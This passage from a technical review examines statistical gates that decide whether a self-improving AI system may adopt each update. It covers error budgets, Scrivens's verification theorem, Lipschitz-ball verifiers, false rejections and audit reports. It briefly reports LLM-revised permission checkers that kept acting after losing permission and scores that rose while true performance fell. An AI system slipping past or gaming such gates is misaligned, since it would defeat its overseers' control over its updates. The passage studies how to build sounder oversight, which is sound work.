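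In practice, the loss caused by the condition also depends on how often the learner must satisfy it. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a method that must meet the condition only at set checkpoints, so the learner can fall below the limit between checkpoints and recover. Wu, Shariff and colleagues found that the worst-case loss is the same even if the condition applies only at the end of the run. In their simulations, however, a method with only this final requirement did much better because it could explore from the start.

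## Whether total risk can stay bounded while improvement continues

Dividing an error budget among an endless series of updates makes the tests ever stricter, so real improvements become harder to accept. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, concludes that improvement must end if every update is tested on the same amount of evidence and the tests tighten quickly enough, but can continue indefinitely if each new update is tested on slightly more evidence than the last. The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026 and seems to have no published replies.

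### Two conditions

Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts update n if that update is unsafe. Let TPRₙ, the *true-positive rate*, be the probability that it accepts update n if the update is safe. Scrivens requires

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first sum is the expected number of false acceptances if every update were unsafe. If it is finite, the gate will almost certainly make only finitely many false acceptances, and it has some chance of making none, though that chance may be low. For example, if the sum is 1, spread evenly over a million unsafe updates, the gate rejects them all only 37% of the time.

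The second sum is the expected number of acceptances if every update were safe. If this sum is finite, the gate eventually stops accepting anything. Both sums are zero for a gate that rejects everything, so it meets the first condition and fails the second. PACE, ZayxShawn's gate, allows a 5% error for every candidate, so its first sum is infinite.

### Why the two sums conflict

Scrivens considers gates that reduce each update to a set of measurements and accept it if they fall in a chosen region. The argument assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any region containing some safe updates also contains some unsafe ones. The gate then cannot accept any safe updates without taking some risk. Hölder's inequality limits how many it can accept for a given risk:

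TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and C = exp(βD).

Here D is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how much the measurements of safe updates differ from those of unsafe updates, and α is any number above 1 for which D is finite. Because β is below 1, the limit falls more slowly than the risk, but it still falls to zero.

In the simplest case, the gate uses one score, which follows one bell curve for safe updates and another of the same width for unsafe ones. The *separation* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. With a separation of 1 and α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is about 2.72. If the gate allows a risk of one in a million, it can accept at most 0.027% of safe updates.

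Now let the risk follow a power law, δₙ = c/nᵖ with p above 1, which has a finite sum. The inequality becomes

TPRₙ ≤ C c^β / n^(pβ),

and this also has a finite sum if pβ is above 1. A large enough α makes that true, provided that D is still finite. Under the inverse-square schedule from earlier, with a total budget of 5%, the sum is at most

2.72 × 0.0304^(2/3) × 3.60 = 0.95.

Such a gate would accept fewer than one safe update on average, however long it ran. For the robot arm, a six-point gain measured with 100 attempts per policy has a separation of about 1, so this limit would apply to a gate that never used more than 100 attempts per policy.

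The proof does not cover schedules that shrink more slowly than any such power law. One example is δₙ = c/(n ln² n), which also has a finite sum. Raising each term to a power below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the inequality no longer limits the total number of acceptances. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate can then meet both conditions, and it does when the scores follow a bell curve. This exception matters because Sengupta's error schedule is of this type.

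### The ceiling for a finite run

Meeting the second condition may still take an impractically long time. Scrivens therefore also calculates the most that a gate can accept in N updates with a total risk budget B. For bell-curve scores with separation s, the ceiling is

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Dividing the budget equally gives the highest total, so no other schedule can do better.

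If a risk budget of 1 is split evenly across a million updates, each update gets a risk of one in a million. Φ⁻¹ of that risk is −4.75. Adding the separation, here 1, gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.0000872, so the gate can accept about 87 of a million safe updates. With a budget of 0.05, it could accept about eight.

With a separation of 3, the sum becomes −1.75 and the ceiling becomes about 40,000. The table lists the ceiling for other cases with a budget of 1. It also lists the approximate number of attempts per policy needed to produce each separation, given the arm's six-point gain.

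| Safe updates offered | Separation 1 (110 attempts) | Separation 3 (980 attempts) | Separation 5 (2,700 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 75 | 99.6 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 2,400 | 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 40,000 | 597,000 |

Scrivens contrasts the figure of 87 with about 500,000 acceptances for the alternative gate described below, and calls the ceiling universal. The ceiling does hold for every risk schedule, but its value depends very strongly on the separation.

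### Letting the evidence grow

In Scrivens's theorem the separation is fixed, which makes sense for a gate that inspects an update's parameters, since looking at the same numbers again reveals nothing new. A gate that runs the candidate can increase the separation by running more trials. If g is the true gain, σ the standard deviation of the difference on one trial and n the number of trials per policy, then

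separation = g√n / σ.

To accept 92% of six-point gains, the arm's gate needs a separation of about −Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1.4. The table shows what this requires under the inverse-square schedule with a 5% budget, using the normal approximation.

| Update number | Permitted risk | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3 in a million | 3,800 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion | 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 trillion | 8,700 |

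This gate meets both conditions because its risks add up to 5% and its true-positive rate stays at 92%. The permitted risk falls by a factor of a trillion, but the number of trials rises only about sevenfold, because it grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ). The normal approximation is unreliable for such tiny risks. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid guarantee, and the number of pairs it requires grows in a similar way, from about 6,600 to 28,500.

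Scrivens extends the theorem to distributions that change over time, but only if the divergence D stays below a fixed limit. For bell curves, D is αs²/2, which grows in proportion to the number of trials and eventually passes any limit. Scrivens also says the finite ceiling doesn't require the distributions to stay the same, but the formula uses the same separation for every update.

Scrivens also argues that if a gate has to learn from labelled past updates which new ones are safe, its training set must grow at least as fast as n²ᵖ, or n⁴ under the inverse-square schedule. Direct testing needs far less data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) analyses a gate that requires a lower error on separate validation data, with an allowance proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is now the number of validation examples and K limits the complexity of the permitted models.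 If K stays fixed, the data again need to grow only with ln(1/δ).

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) designs a gate for an unlimited series of updates. The gate tests each candidate on a fresh sample and assigns it its own share of the error budget. A planning formula relates the sample size to the chance of accepting an update with a given gain. Lonkar tested the method only in a stylised simulation.

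The number of trials per update still grows without limit. The millionth update would take the arm 17,400 grasps, or 12 days at one a minute, compared with less than two days for the first. If the owner fixes the number of trials instead, the gate can eventually stop accepting updates, as it did in Ma and Wu's pushing simulation.

More trials also cannot correct a biased score. An automatic judge that overrates a candidate by five points will still do so after a million trials. Lonkar's gate therefore compares the judge with a more trusted evaluation for each candidate and subtracts an allowance for the discrepancy. Moser and colleagues show that a score can rise while true performance falls, even without noise. In their example, a program solves 20 tasks correctly but too slowly to score on a timed test. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one task and breaks another. After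 ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

### What the classifier experiments add

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports experiments on the theorem. Most use a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The updates were random changes to the network's parameters, and Scrivens tested 18 classifier set-ups that predicted from the parameters which updates were safe. All 18 failed the two conditions, including networks that classified their training examples perfectly.

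Sixteen of the 18 gates never changed after training, so their false-acceptance rate never fell and the first sum had to be infinite. Any imperfect gate with a fixed threshold would fail the same way. In a test on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe updates and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counted this as a failure because the 18.5% stayed constant. Of the two gates that adapted, one soon rejected everything and the other's false-acceptance rate hardly declined.

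On three standard simulated robots, the measured separations were between 0.06 and 0.09, so the parameters gave almost no information about safety. At a separation of 0.09, the ceiling for a million updates with a budget of 1 is below two acceptances. This is a good reason not to rely on a classifier that uses only parameters.

Scrivens also tried three gates that ran each candidate in simulation. With short runs, all three accepted unsafe updates. With full runs, two made no false acceptances in 200 updates and still accepted safe ones, but the third got worse. Scrivens discounts the two successes because a full run is essentially the test that defined safety. That explains why the two gates made no false acceptances, but it also shows that a gate's limits depend on the evidence it gathers.

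### Accepting only inside a proven region

Scrivens's proposed escape is a *verifier* that accepts an update only when a mathematical argument guarantees its safety. For the obstacle course it works as follows:

1. Check that one policy is safe and measure its margin m, the closest it comes to an obstacle. In the experiment m was 0.326.
2. Find a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The estimate was 44.57.
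3. Accept any policy whose parameters lie within r = m/L = 0.0073 of the checked policy's.

Inside this ball, the path can't shift far enough to reach an obstacle. If m and L are correct, the gate makes no false acceptances on the scenarios it covers, and its true-positive rate can stay above zero. In Moser and colleagues' terms, the gate is sound but not complete, so it does not contradict their impossibility result.

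The verifier is also subject to Scrivens's theorem when the theorem's assumptions hold. It is a yes-or-no rule applied to the parameters, and if every region with safe updates contained unsafe ones, no safe ball could exist. The verifier works because that assumption is false close to a policy with a margin. The important difference is therefore the information about the region built into the gate, and a classifier that happened to learn the same ball would do equally well.

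The ball is also very small. When Scrivens tested it with random changes of the size given to the classifiers, it accepted none of 200, although about 19% of such changes were safe. When the changes were 30 times smaller, it accepted all 500, but none of them was unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well. The estimate of 500,000 acceptances in a million also assumes changes small enough for half of them to fall inside the ball.

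The region shrinks further when the Lipschitz constants are proved rather than measured. Scrivens derived such constants mathematically for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. On the 240-parameter controller, two of them were 13 and 378 times larger than the measured sensitivity, which makes the ball smaller by the same factors.

For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Scrivens estimated the constant from 100 random probes and multiplied the estimate by five. The updates changed 147,456 added parameters. An update counted as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 updates tested inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The verifier therefore accepted 50 of the 142 safe updates, a true-positive rate of 0.352, and rejected the other 92, or 65%.

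That rate depends on how many updates Scrivens chose to test in each place. With 100 inside and 50 outside, it would have been about 68%. The test also included only eight unsafe updates, and rejecting all eight is compatible with a false-acceptance rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which studies automatic checks on agents' work, calculates that a check must reject all of about 59 separate failing cases to show a rate of at most 5%.

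The estimated constant, L, is also doubtful. With a margin of 16.31 and L = 0.168, the formula gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The eight unsafe updates lay somewhere beyond 3.8. If any of them lay within 97, L was too low to guarantee safety, despite the fivefold safety factor.

To move further, the verifier can check a new policy near the edge of the ball and draw another ball around it. On a simulated reaching arm without obstacles, ten successive balls raised performance in all five runs with no false acceptances. With obstacles added, the verifier made six false acceptances in 400 checks in one run out of five, which a valid constant should have prevented. In another run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and performance stopped improving after the sixth ball.

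Scrivens also used this method while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The verifier accepted 158 of 200 training steps, and the model passed all 42 full safety checks, each with ten prompts. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 full checks failed and the final model was unsafe. Scrivens maintains that the guarantee holds whichever safety check is used, but a gate with no false acceptances should not leave an unsafe model in place.

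### Safe updates and beneficial ones

Scrivens calls the sum of true-positive rates "utility", but this sum counts safe updates whether or not they improve anything. In the GPT-2 test, an update that raised perplexity from 16 to 32 would have counted as safe, although it would have made the model much worse. The changes inside the ball did little harm, raising perplexity by at most about 0.05, but the test did not measure whether any of them helped. In another experiment, the verifier accepted all 200 steps intended to improve the obstacle-course controller, and performance rose by 3% in total.

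Gao and colleagues avoid this confusion by using the three categories described earlier. Lonkar's contract likewise requires a gain and limits losses, and it adds mandatory checks such as tool permissions. A ball verifier could take over some of the protective checks, but the gate would still need trials to show a gain.

If the second condition counted only beneficial updates, a gate could not meet it on a fixed set of tasks. For example, if each adopted update must raise the arm's success rate on one grasp by five percentage points, the arm can adopt at most 20 updates before it reaches 100%. Improvement can continue without limit only if new tasks keep arriving. If the gate tests every old task separately, the number of trials per update grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, much faster than the logarithmic growth that the error budget alone requires.

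## Diagnosing false rejections and setting the gate

An audit can show that a gate refused a good update without showing why. The engineer can usually find out by replaying the decision from the log and changing one thing at a time, such as using a smaller margin, fewer protected tasks or corrected labels. The change that turns the refusal into an acceptance points to the cause. This requires the log to hold the result of every trial, because the engineer can't recalculate the decision from the verdict alone.

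A single false rejection is weak evidence that the gate is faulty. A gate with 80% power rejects one good candidate in five even when it works as planned, so the engineer should look for a cause that several audited false rejections share.

### From a missed update to its cause

| Cause | Pattern in the log | Repair | Cost or risk of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor screening | The candidate has no confirmation trials, and audits find good candidates among those dropped | Lower the screening threshold, or send some dropped candidates forward at random | More confirmations, which use trials and error budget |
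| Expired evidence | Refusals of every kind of candidate begin soon after a rule, task or piece of equipment changed | Relabel or replace the old cases and retest the incumbent | New tests, and possible mistakes in the new labels |
| Cases that cannot show the gain | Candidate and incumbent tie on almost every case but differ on the audit's cases | Add cases or a measure that would register the gain | Scores no longer match earlier rounds, and the new cases may favour one candidate |
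| Too demanding a margin | The lower bound shows a gain but falls short of the margin | Reduce the margin | More adoptions with little or no gain |
| Too many protected tasks | The new task passes and the old tasks show few losses, but their bounds still fall short | Raise the trial budget as tasks accumulate, or test old tasks in groups | More trials, or weaker protection for each task |
| Too few samples | The interval on the new task is wide and contains the threshold | Run more pairs or use a tighter bound | Time, wear and delay |

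The engineer should check the first three causes before the others. Running more trials doesn't help a candidate that never reached the gate, and if the cases or labels are wrong, it only increases confidence in a wrong verdict.

In the earlier arm example, screening required a measured gain of four points with 100 attempts per policy, which rejected about 37% of candidates with a true gain of six points. Requiring only a gain above zero would lower that false rejection rate to about 17%, but it would also send half of the candidates with no true gain to confirmation, instead of 27%.

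Ma and Wu's paired gate, which stopped after about three adoptions per run, is the clearest case of a gate protecting too many tasks. Testing old tasks as a group would help, but it would weaken the protection. With ten old grasps and 12 pairs on each, 120 pairs without a loss would rule out an average drop of more than five points, at the error allowance used earlier. But a candidate that is 20 points worse on one grasp would still have about a 7% chance of losing none of its 12 pairs there.

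### Why one published gate missed useful updates

*BRIDGE*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, reports its results in enough detail to try this procedure on a real gate. The gate accepts or rejects updates to classifiers for tabular data. It splits up to 1,800 labelled records into three parts, picks the best of 173 model variants using two of them, and measures that variant's gain on the third. It repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This method, called *cross-fitting*, ensures that no update is judged on the records used to choose it. The gate then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update if the gain exceeds half a point in about 95% of the resamples. Before deployment, it chooses a variant again using all the records, so the deployed version may differ from the ones it tested.

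On 11 new datasets, a naive rule that accepted any rise in the validation score adopted 1,064 updates in 1,100 decisions, and 203 of them (19.1%) brought no improvement. The gate adopted 284 updates, and only three (1.1%) brought none. But the naive rule adopted about 655 updates that truly gained more than half a point, and the gate missed 58% of these, adopting only about 274.

The margin accounts for about a third of those 381 misses. Without it, the lower bound only has to exceed zero, and the gate adopts 147 more updates. About 124 of them gain more than half a point, about 14 gain less and nine bring no improvement. Many owners would accept that trade-off, but it isn't always so favourable. On 11 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, dropping the margin raised the share of adoptions without improvement from 1.2% to 8.9%.

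The other two-thirds of the missed updates failed even without a margin, which suggests there was too little evidence. Cross-fitting also understated the gain by about a third of a point on average, probably because it chooses each variant from only two-thirds of the records. More data helped in another group of datasets, where the gate adopted 21 updates per 100 decisions with 1,000 records, 25 with 2,430 and 31 with 6,000, while the share without improvement fell from 1.1% to 0.4%.

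The choice of measure mattered far more on datasets where one class was rare. When that class made up 5% of the records, the gate adopted 36 updates in 500 decisions using weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. Using balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, it adopted 398, all of which improved that measure. The gate also used each measure to choose the candidates, so the two counts come from different sets of candidates. Still, an engineer who saw only the 36 adoptions might have spent money on more data when the problem was that weighted F1 barely changes when performance on a rare class improves.

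### A higher gain per update but a lower total

The gate's average gain per adopted update was 3.85 points on the 11 new datasets, compared with 1.56 for the naive rule. *BRIDGE* emphasises this ratio, but the gate adopted far fewer updates. Multiplying the average gain by the number of adoptions gives the totals below. Gains are in points of weighted F1, except in the medical tasks, which use points of net benefit (explained below).

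| Setting | Total gain per 100 decisions, naive rule | Total gain per 100 decisions, gate | Useful updates missed | Average gain of refused updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 151 | 99 | 58% | 0.7 |
| Synthetic tasks | 148 | 112 | 45% | 0.6 |
| Medical tasks | 220 | 208 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 39 supporting datasets | 111 | 72 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 14 OpenML datasets | 61 | 30 | 66% | 0.4 |

The naive rule had the higher total everywhere, even after subtracting the losses from its bad adoptions. The "useful updates" are those the naive rule adopted that gained more than half a point. The last column covers every update the naive rule adopted and the gate refused, including those that did harm. On the new datasets, these 780 updates gained 0.7 points each on average, so refusing them all was worthwhile only if avoiding a model replacement is worth more than 0.7 points. If it were worth half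 a point, the gate would do better than the naive rule on the medical tasks and the OpenML datasets and worse on the other three groups.

These experiments do not show what happens as updates accumulate, because each decision starts from a newly trained incumbent. Over a long series of updates, bio-creep could affect any measure the gate does not check. The medical tasks used *net benefit*, in which one correctly flagged patient here offset four wrongly flagged ones. Per 1,000 patients, the adopted updates flagged 91 more people who had the condition and 197 more who did not. Net benefit rose, but the share of healthy people left unflagged fell by at least 19 percentage points.

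Such an update would be unacceptable under a contract like Feng, Emerson and Simon's, with a five-point margin on each measure, so refusing it would be correct. But part of the change may have been desirable, because the starting model used a default cutoff that nobody had chosen for medical use.

Feng and colleagues' error ratio counts only designated improvements, whereas the yield in *BRIDGE* includes every adoption. Neither figure includes the good versions that a gate rejected. In Feng and colleagues' work, those losses appear only in the cumulative utility.

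### Tolerances that block large repairs

A gate can also be too strict about losses on old cases. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates a lender's compliance check. The program flags a case when someone who owns at least 25% of a company has a relevant alert, such as bad press coverage. A regulator then changes the rule, and a search procedure without a language model proposes changes to the program. The gate requires a statistically clear reduction in errors. It also rejects any new version that fails on more than 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right.

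In the hardest setting, the new rule measured ownership through chains of companies. The gate refused the exactly correct replacement 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. The refusals came from random errors, which the simulation added by reversing the program's answer in 2% of cases. Where the old rule was wrong, a reversal made it seem right and the correct rule seem wrong. The correct replacement therefore seemed to break some cases, and the number grew with the number it repaired. Once the old rule is wrong on about a fifth of cases, these apparent failures alone exceed the 0.5% tolerance.

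This appears in a log as a large gain on the target error and a small, scattered loss elsewhere. Doubling the tolerance to 1% let all ten runs recover. Akhtyamov notes that the gate adopted no harmful change at either tolerance, so the experiment does not measure how much protection the stricter tolerance provides. A better fix would scale the tolerance to the random errors expected on the cases that a candidate changes, which would address the cause without allowing every candidate twice the loss.

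### When the evidence has expired

The same simulation shows that old labels can block learning completely. One version of the gate kept judging candidates by the regulator's old rule, under which a correct repair looks like a new source of errors. It refused all 8,490 candidates, 470 of which were the exactly correct program. When the ownership threshold rose from 25% to 40%, this version kept wrongly flagging 28% of clean cases. With labels based on the new rule, the rate fell to 1.9%.

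To relabel the cases, someone has to write the new rule as a program and apply it to the stored facts. Akhtyamov warns that the learner will follow any mistake in that program, so a second person should check it.

A long run of refusals does not prove that the evidence has expired. Under the chain-ownership rule, the gate refused all 1,890 candidates when the search could change only thresholds and the types of alert that counted. Those refusals were correct because no such change could express the new rule. An engineer can distinguish correct refusals from false ones by testing the gate with a candidate that experts know to be correct. If the gate refuses that candidate too, the problem lies in the evidence or the tolerance.

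Old evidence can also keep a dangerous incumbent in place. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly revised programs that check permissions. One revision saved money by reusing a stored permission until its version number changed. Later, the permission also came to depend on an earlier grant, but withdrawing that grant did not change the version number. The program had passed every original test, yet it kept acting after it had lost permission.

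In 22 of 48 runs, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in use even though the archive held a correct one. More training could not fix these missed opportunities. Retesting the stored programs and continuing the search left no unsafe program on the main tests and three on a separate set. In a related experiment with 72 runs, retesting only the program that the editor revised next left 22 unsafe programs in use, while retesting the program that would run left none.

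Rejecting every candidate does not protect a system if the incumbent has failed. Zhang and colleagues examined 432 sets of candidates with full testing. In 14 sets, no candidate passed, and the usual rule of keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running. Returning to the original program was safe in all 14 because it still met the contract, but an older version does not always do so. A gate therefore needs a rule for when no candidate passes, such as restoring a stored version that passes the current tests and pausing if none does.

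Retesting costs money, and its benefit depends on how long the results stay valid. In another part of the study, full validation kept the final programs correct, and those programs cut the cost of serving requests by more than 43%, not counting the cost of validation. If one round of tests costs as much as serving 1,000 requests with the original program, the saving covers it after about 2,300 requests. If conditions change more often than that, retesting costs more than the cheaper program saves, and the owner may do better to keep the original.

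### Weighing the two errors

Every repair that reduces misses costs trials or admits more bad updates, so the engineer needs a common measure for both errors. Let p be the share of proposals that are beneficial, G the average gain from one of them and H the average harm from any other. Let m be the probability that the gate misses a beneficial update and a the probability that it accepts one that isn't. The earlier inequality weighed the gains that a gate keeps against the harm that it lets in. Comparing the gate with a perfect one instead gives the expected loss per proposal:

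loss = p × m × G + (1 − p) × a × H.

The table compares three invented gates, and one that accepts nothing, when 30% of proposals are beneficial and each of those gains 2 units.

| Gate | False acceptance | Miss | Loss if harm is 10 | Loss if harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.427 | **0.490** |
| Middle | 0.01 | 0.4 | **0.310** | 0.940 |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.470 | 3.620 |
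| Accepts nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The middle gate is best when the harm is 10, although it accepts ten times as many bad updates as the strict one. With a harm of 100, the strict gate is best, even though it misses 70% of improvements. The range the harm falls in matters more than its exact value. The lenient gate has the lowest loss when the harm is below about 4, the middle gate between 4 and 29, and the strict gate between 29 and 257. Above 257, accepting no updates is better.

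The best choice of gate also depends on the share of proposals that are beneficial. With a harm of 10, the strict gate performs better than the middle one when fewer than about 13% of proposals are beneficial. A gate that suits a learner early on may therefore become too lenient later, when most of the easy improvements are gone.

The same reasoning applies to a single candidate. If the evidence gives it a probability q of being beneficial, accepting it pays off on average when qG > (1 − q)H, or

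q > H / (G + H).

With a gain of 2, the required probability is 83% for a harm of 10 and 98% for a harm of 100.

An audit can supply p, m and a, but estimating the gain, G, requires care. G should be the average gain of the beneficial updates that the gate missed. The average gain of adopted updates would be too high, because gates mostly miss small improvements. If the incumbent has started to fail, G must also include the harm that a working replacement would have prevented.

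### Rollback, staged release and irreversible harm

The harm from a bad update depends partly on how long it stays in use. A bad grasping policy that causes 10 units of harm a week causes 100 if nobody notices it for ten weeks, but only 10 if the operators restore the old policy after one week. In the table, that reduction makes the middle gate better than the strict one. However, the arm may already have trained on data from the bad policy before the rollback, and a false alarm can lead operators to roll back a good update.

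*Staged release* limits harm by giving the new version only part of the work at first. Suppose the first stage handles 5% of the work and catches 90% of bad updates. A bad update that would have caused 100 units of harm now causes about 14.5 on average, with 5 during the first stage and 9.5 from the 10% chance that it goes on to full release. Even if the first stage wrongly stops 10% of good updates, the middle gate's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.49 for the strict gate without staging. This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the amount of work and that problems appear early, though a fault that occurs only in winter could pass a trial in June.

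Neither measure can undo an injury or make leaked information private again. The formula is a poor guide for such harm because it lets a large enough gain outweigh anything. H would depend mostly on rare accidents, which no practical number of trials can measure well. Small risks also add up over many adoptions. If each adoption carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 1,000 adoptions is 63%. The people harmed may also get none of the gain.

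A hard limit deals with this by excluding certain outcomes from the contract, whatever the update gains elsewhere. In the credit simulation, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a rule that had no separate limits and accepted any change that reduced visible errors. Reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so the visible errors included nearly all the false alarms but very few of the missed cases. The rule accepted 550 changes, and 309 of them increased the true error. In 49 of 90 runs, the final program missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

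Even a complete count of errors would not always have revealed the problem. In the middle setting of the chain-ownership rule, the program with no updates made about 556 errors on the final cases, including 29 missed flags. The program without a proper gate made slightly fewer errors, about 538, but 499 of them were missed flags. A separate limit on missed flags would have ruled it out. The proper gate adopted no harmful change in any run, but this is weak evidence because the gate was tuned and audited on alternate cases from the same stream.

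The Kicker Research Team's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a hard limit for a personal health assistant. If an update repeatedly discloses private information without permission in certain test cases, the gate refuses it even if a later repair fixes the problem. This is a cautious choice for medical messages, but it means the gate can reject a repaired version that meets the contract. The owner should count such refusals separately to learn how many acceptable updates the limit blocks.

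A hard limit also needs reliable checks. If a safe candidate must pass 100 independent checks and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time, it passes them all only 37% of the time. Rerunning a failed case removes many false alarms, but it can also let through a real fault that appears only occasionally. Having a second reviewer examine the recording of the failed run is safer. The same limits should apply to the incumbent, or the gate may reject a safer replacement while an incumbent that breaks them keeps running.

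### What a gate report should contain

A report on a gate should let an outsider recalculate its decisions and estimate how often it wrongly accepts or rejects updates. Logs of refusals are a good start. Akhtyamov's gate records the cause, test result and exact version of every proposed change before anything goes into use. *Safe Personal RSI* gives a reason for each of its 20 refusals in 21 attempts, twelve for risk and eight for usefulness. But the proposed edits were deliberately risky, so the high refusal rate was expected and does not show how often the gate would refuse a good update.

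A full report would contain:

- the contract, including the minimum gain, the permitted loss on each task, any hard limits and the date of each change to them;
- the number of candidates proposed, dropped at screening, tested, accepted, rejected and deferred, with the reason for each refusal;
- the trials used for each decision, its share of the error budget, and the gate's power at the minimum gain and at one or two larger gains;
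- the audit's method and sample size, with a miss rate and a false acceptance rate, a range for each, and the raw counts, so that a gate with no adoptions cannot appear perfect;
- the total gain and the average performance of the version in use, beside the gain per adopted update;
- the results of accepting everything and of accepting nothing, on the same candidates where possible;
- the age of the test cases and labels, the date of the last retest of the incumbent, and the rule for what runs when nothing passes;
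- the assumed values of p, G and H, and the range of harm over which the chosen gate remains the best option;
- the time that operators took to notice and reverse bad updates, and the number of good updates they reversed by mistake;
- the cost of the gate's trials, the retests and the audit, each listed separately.
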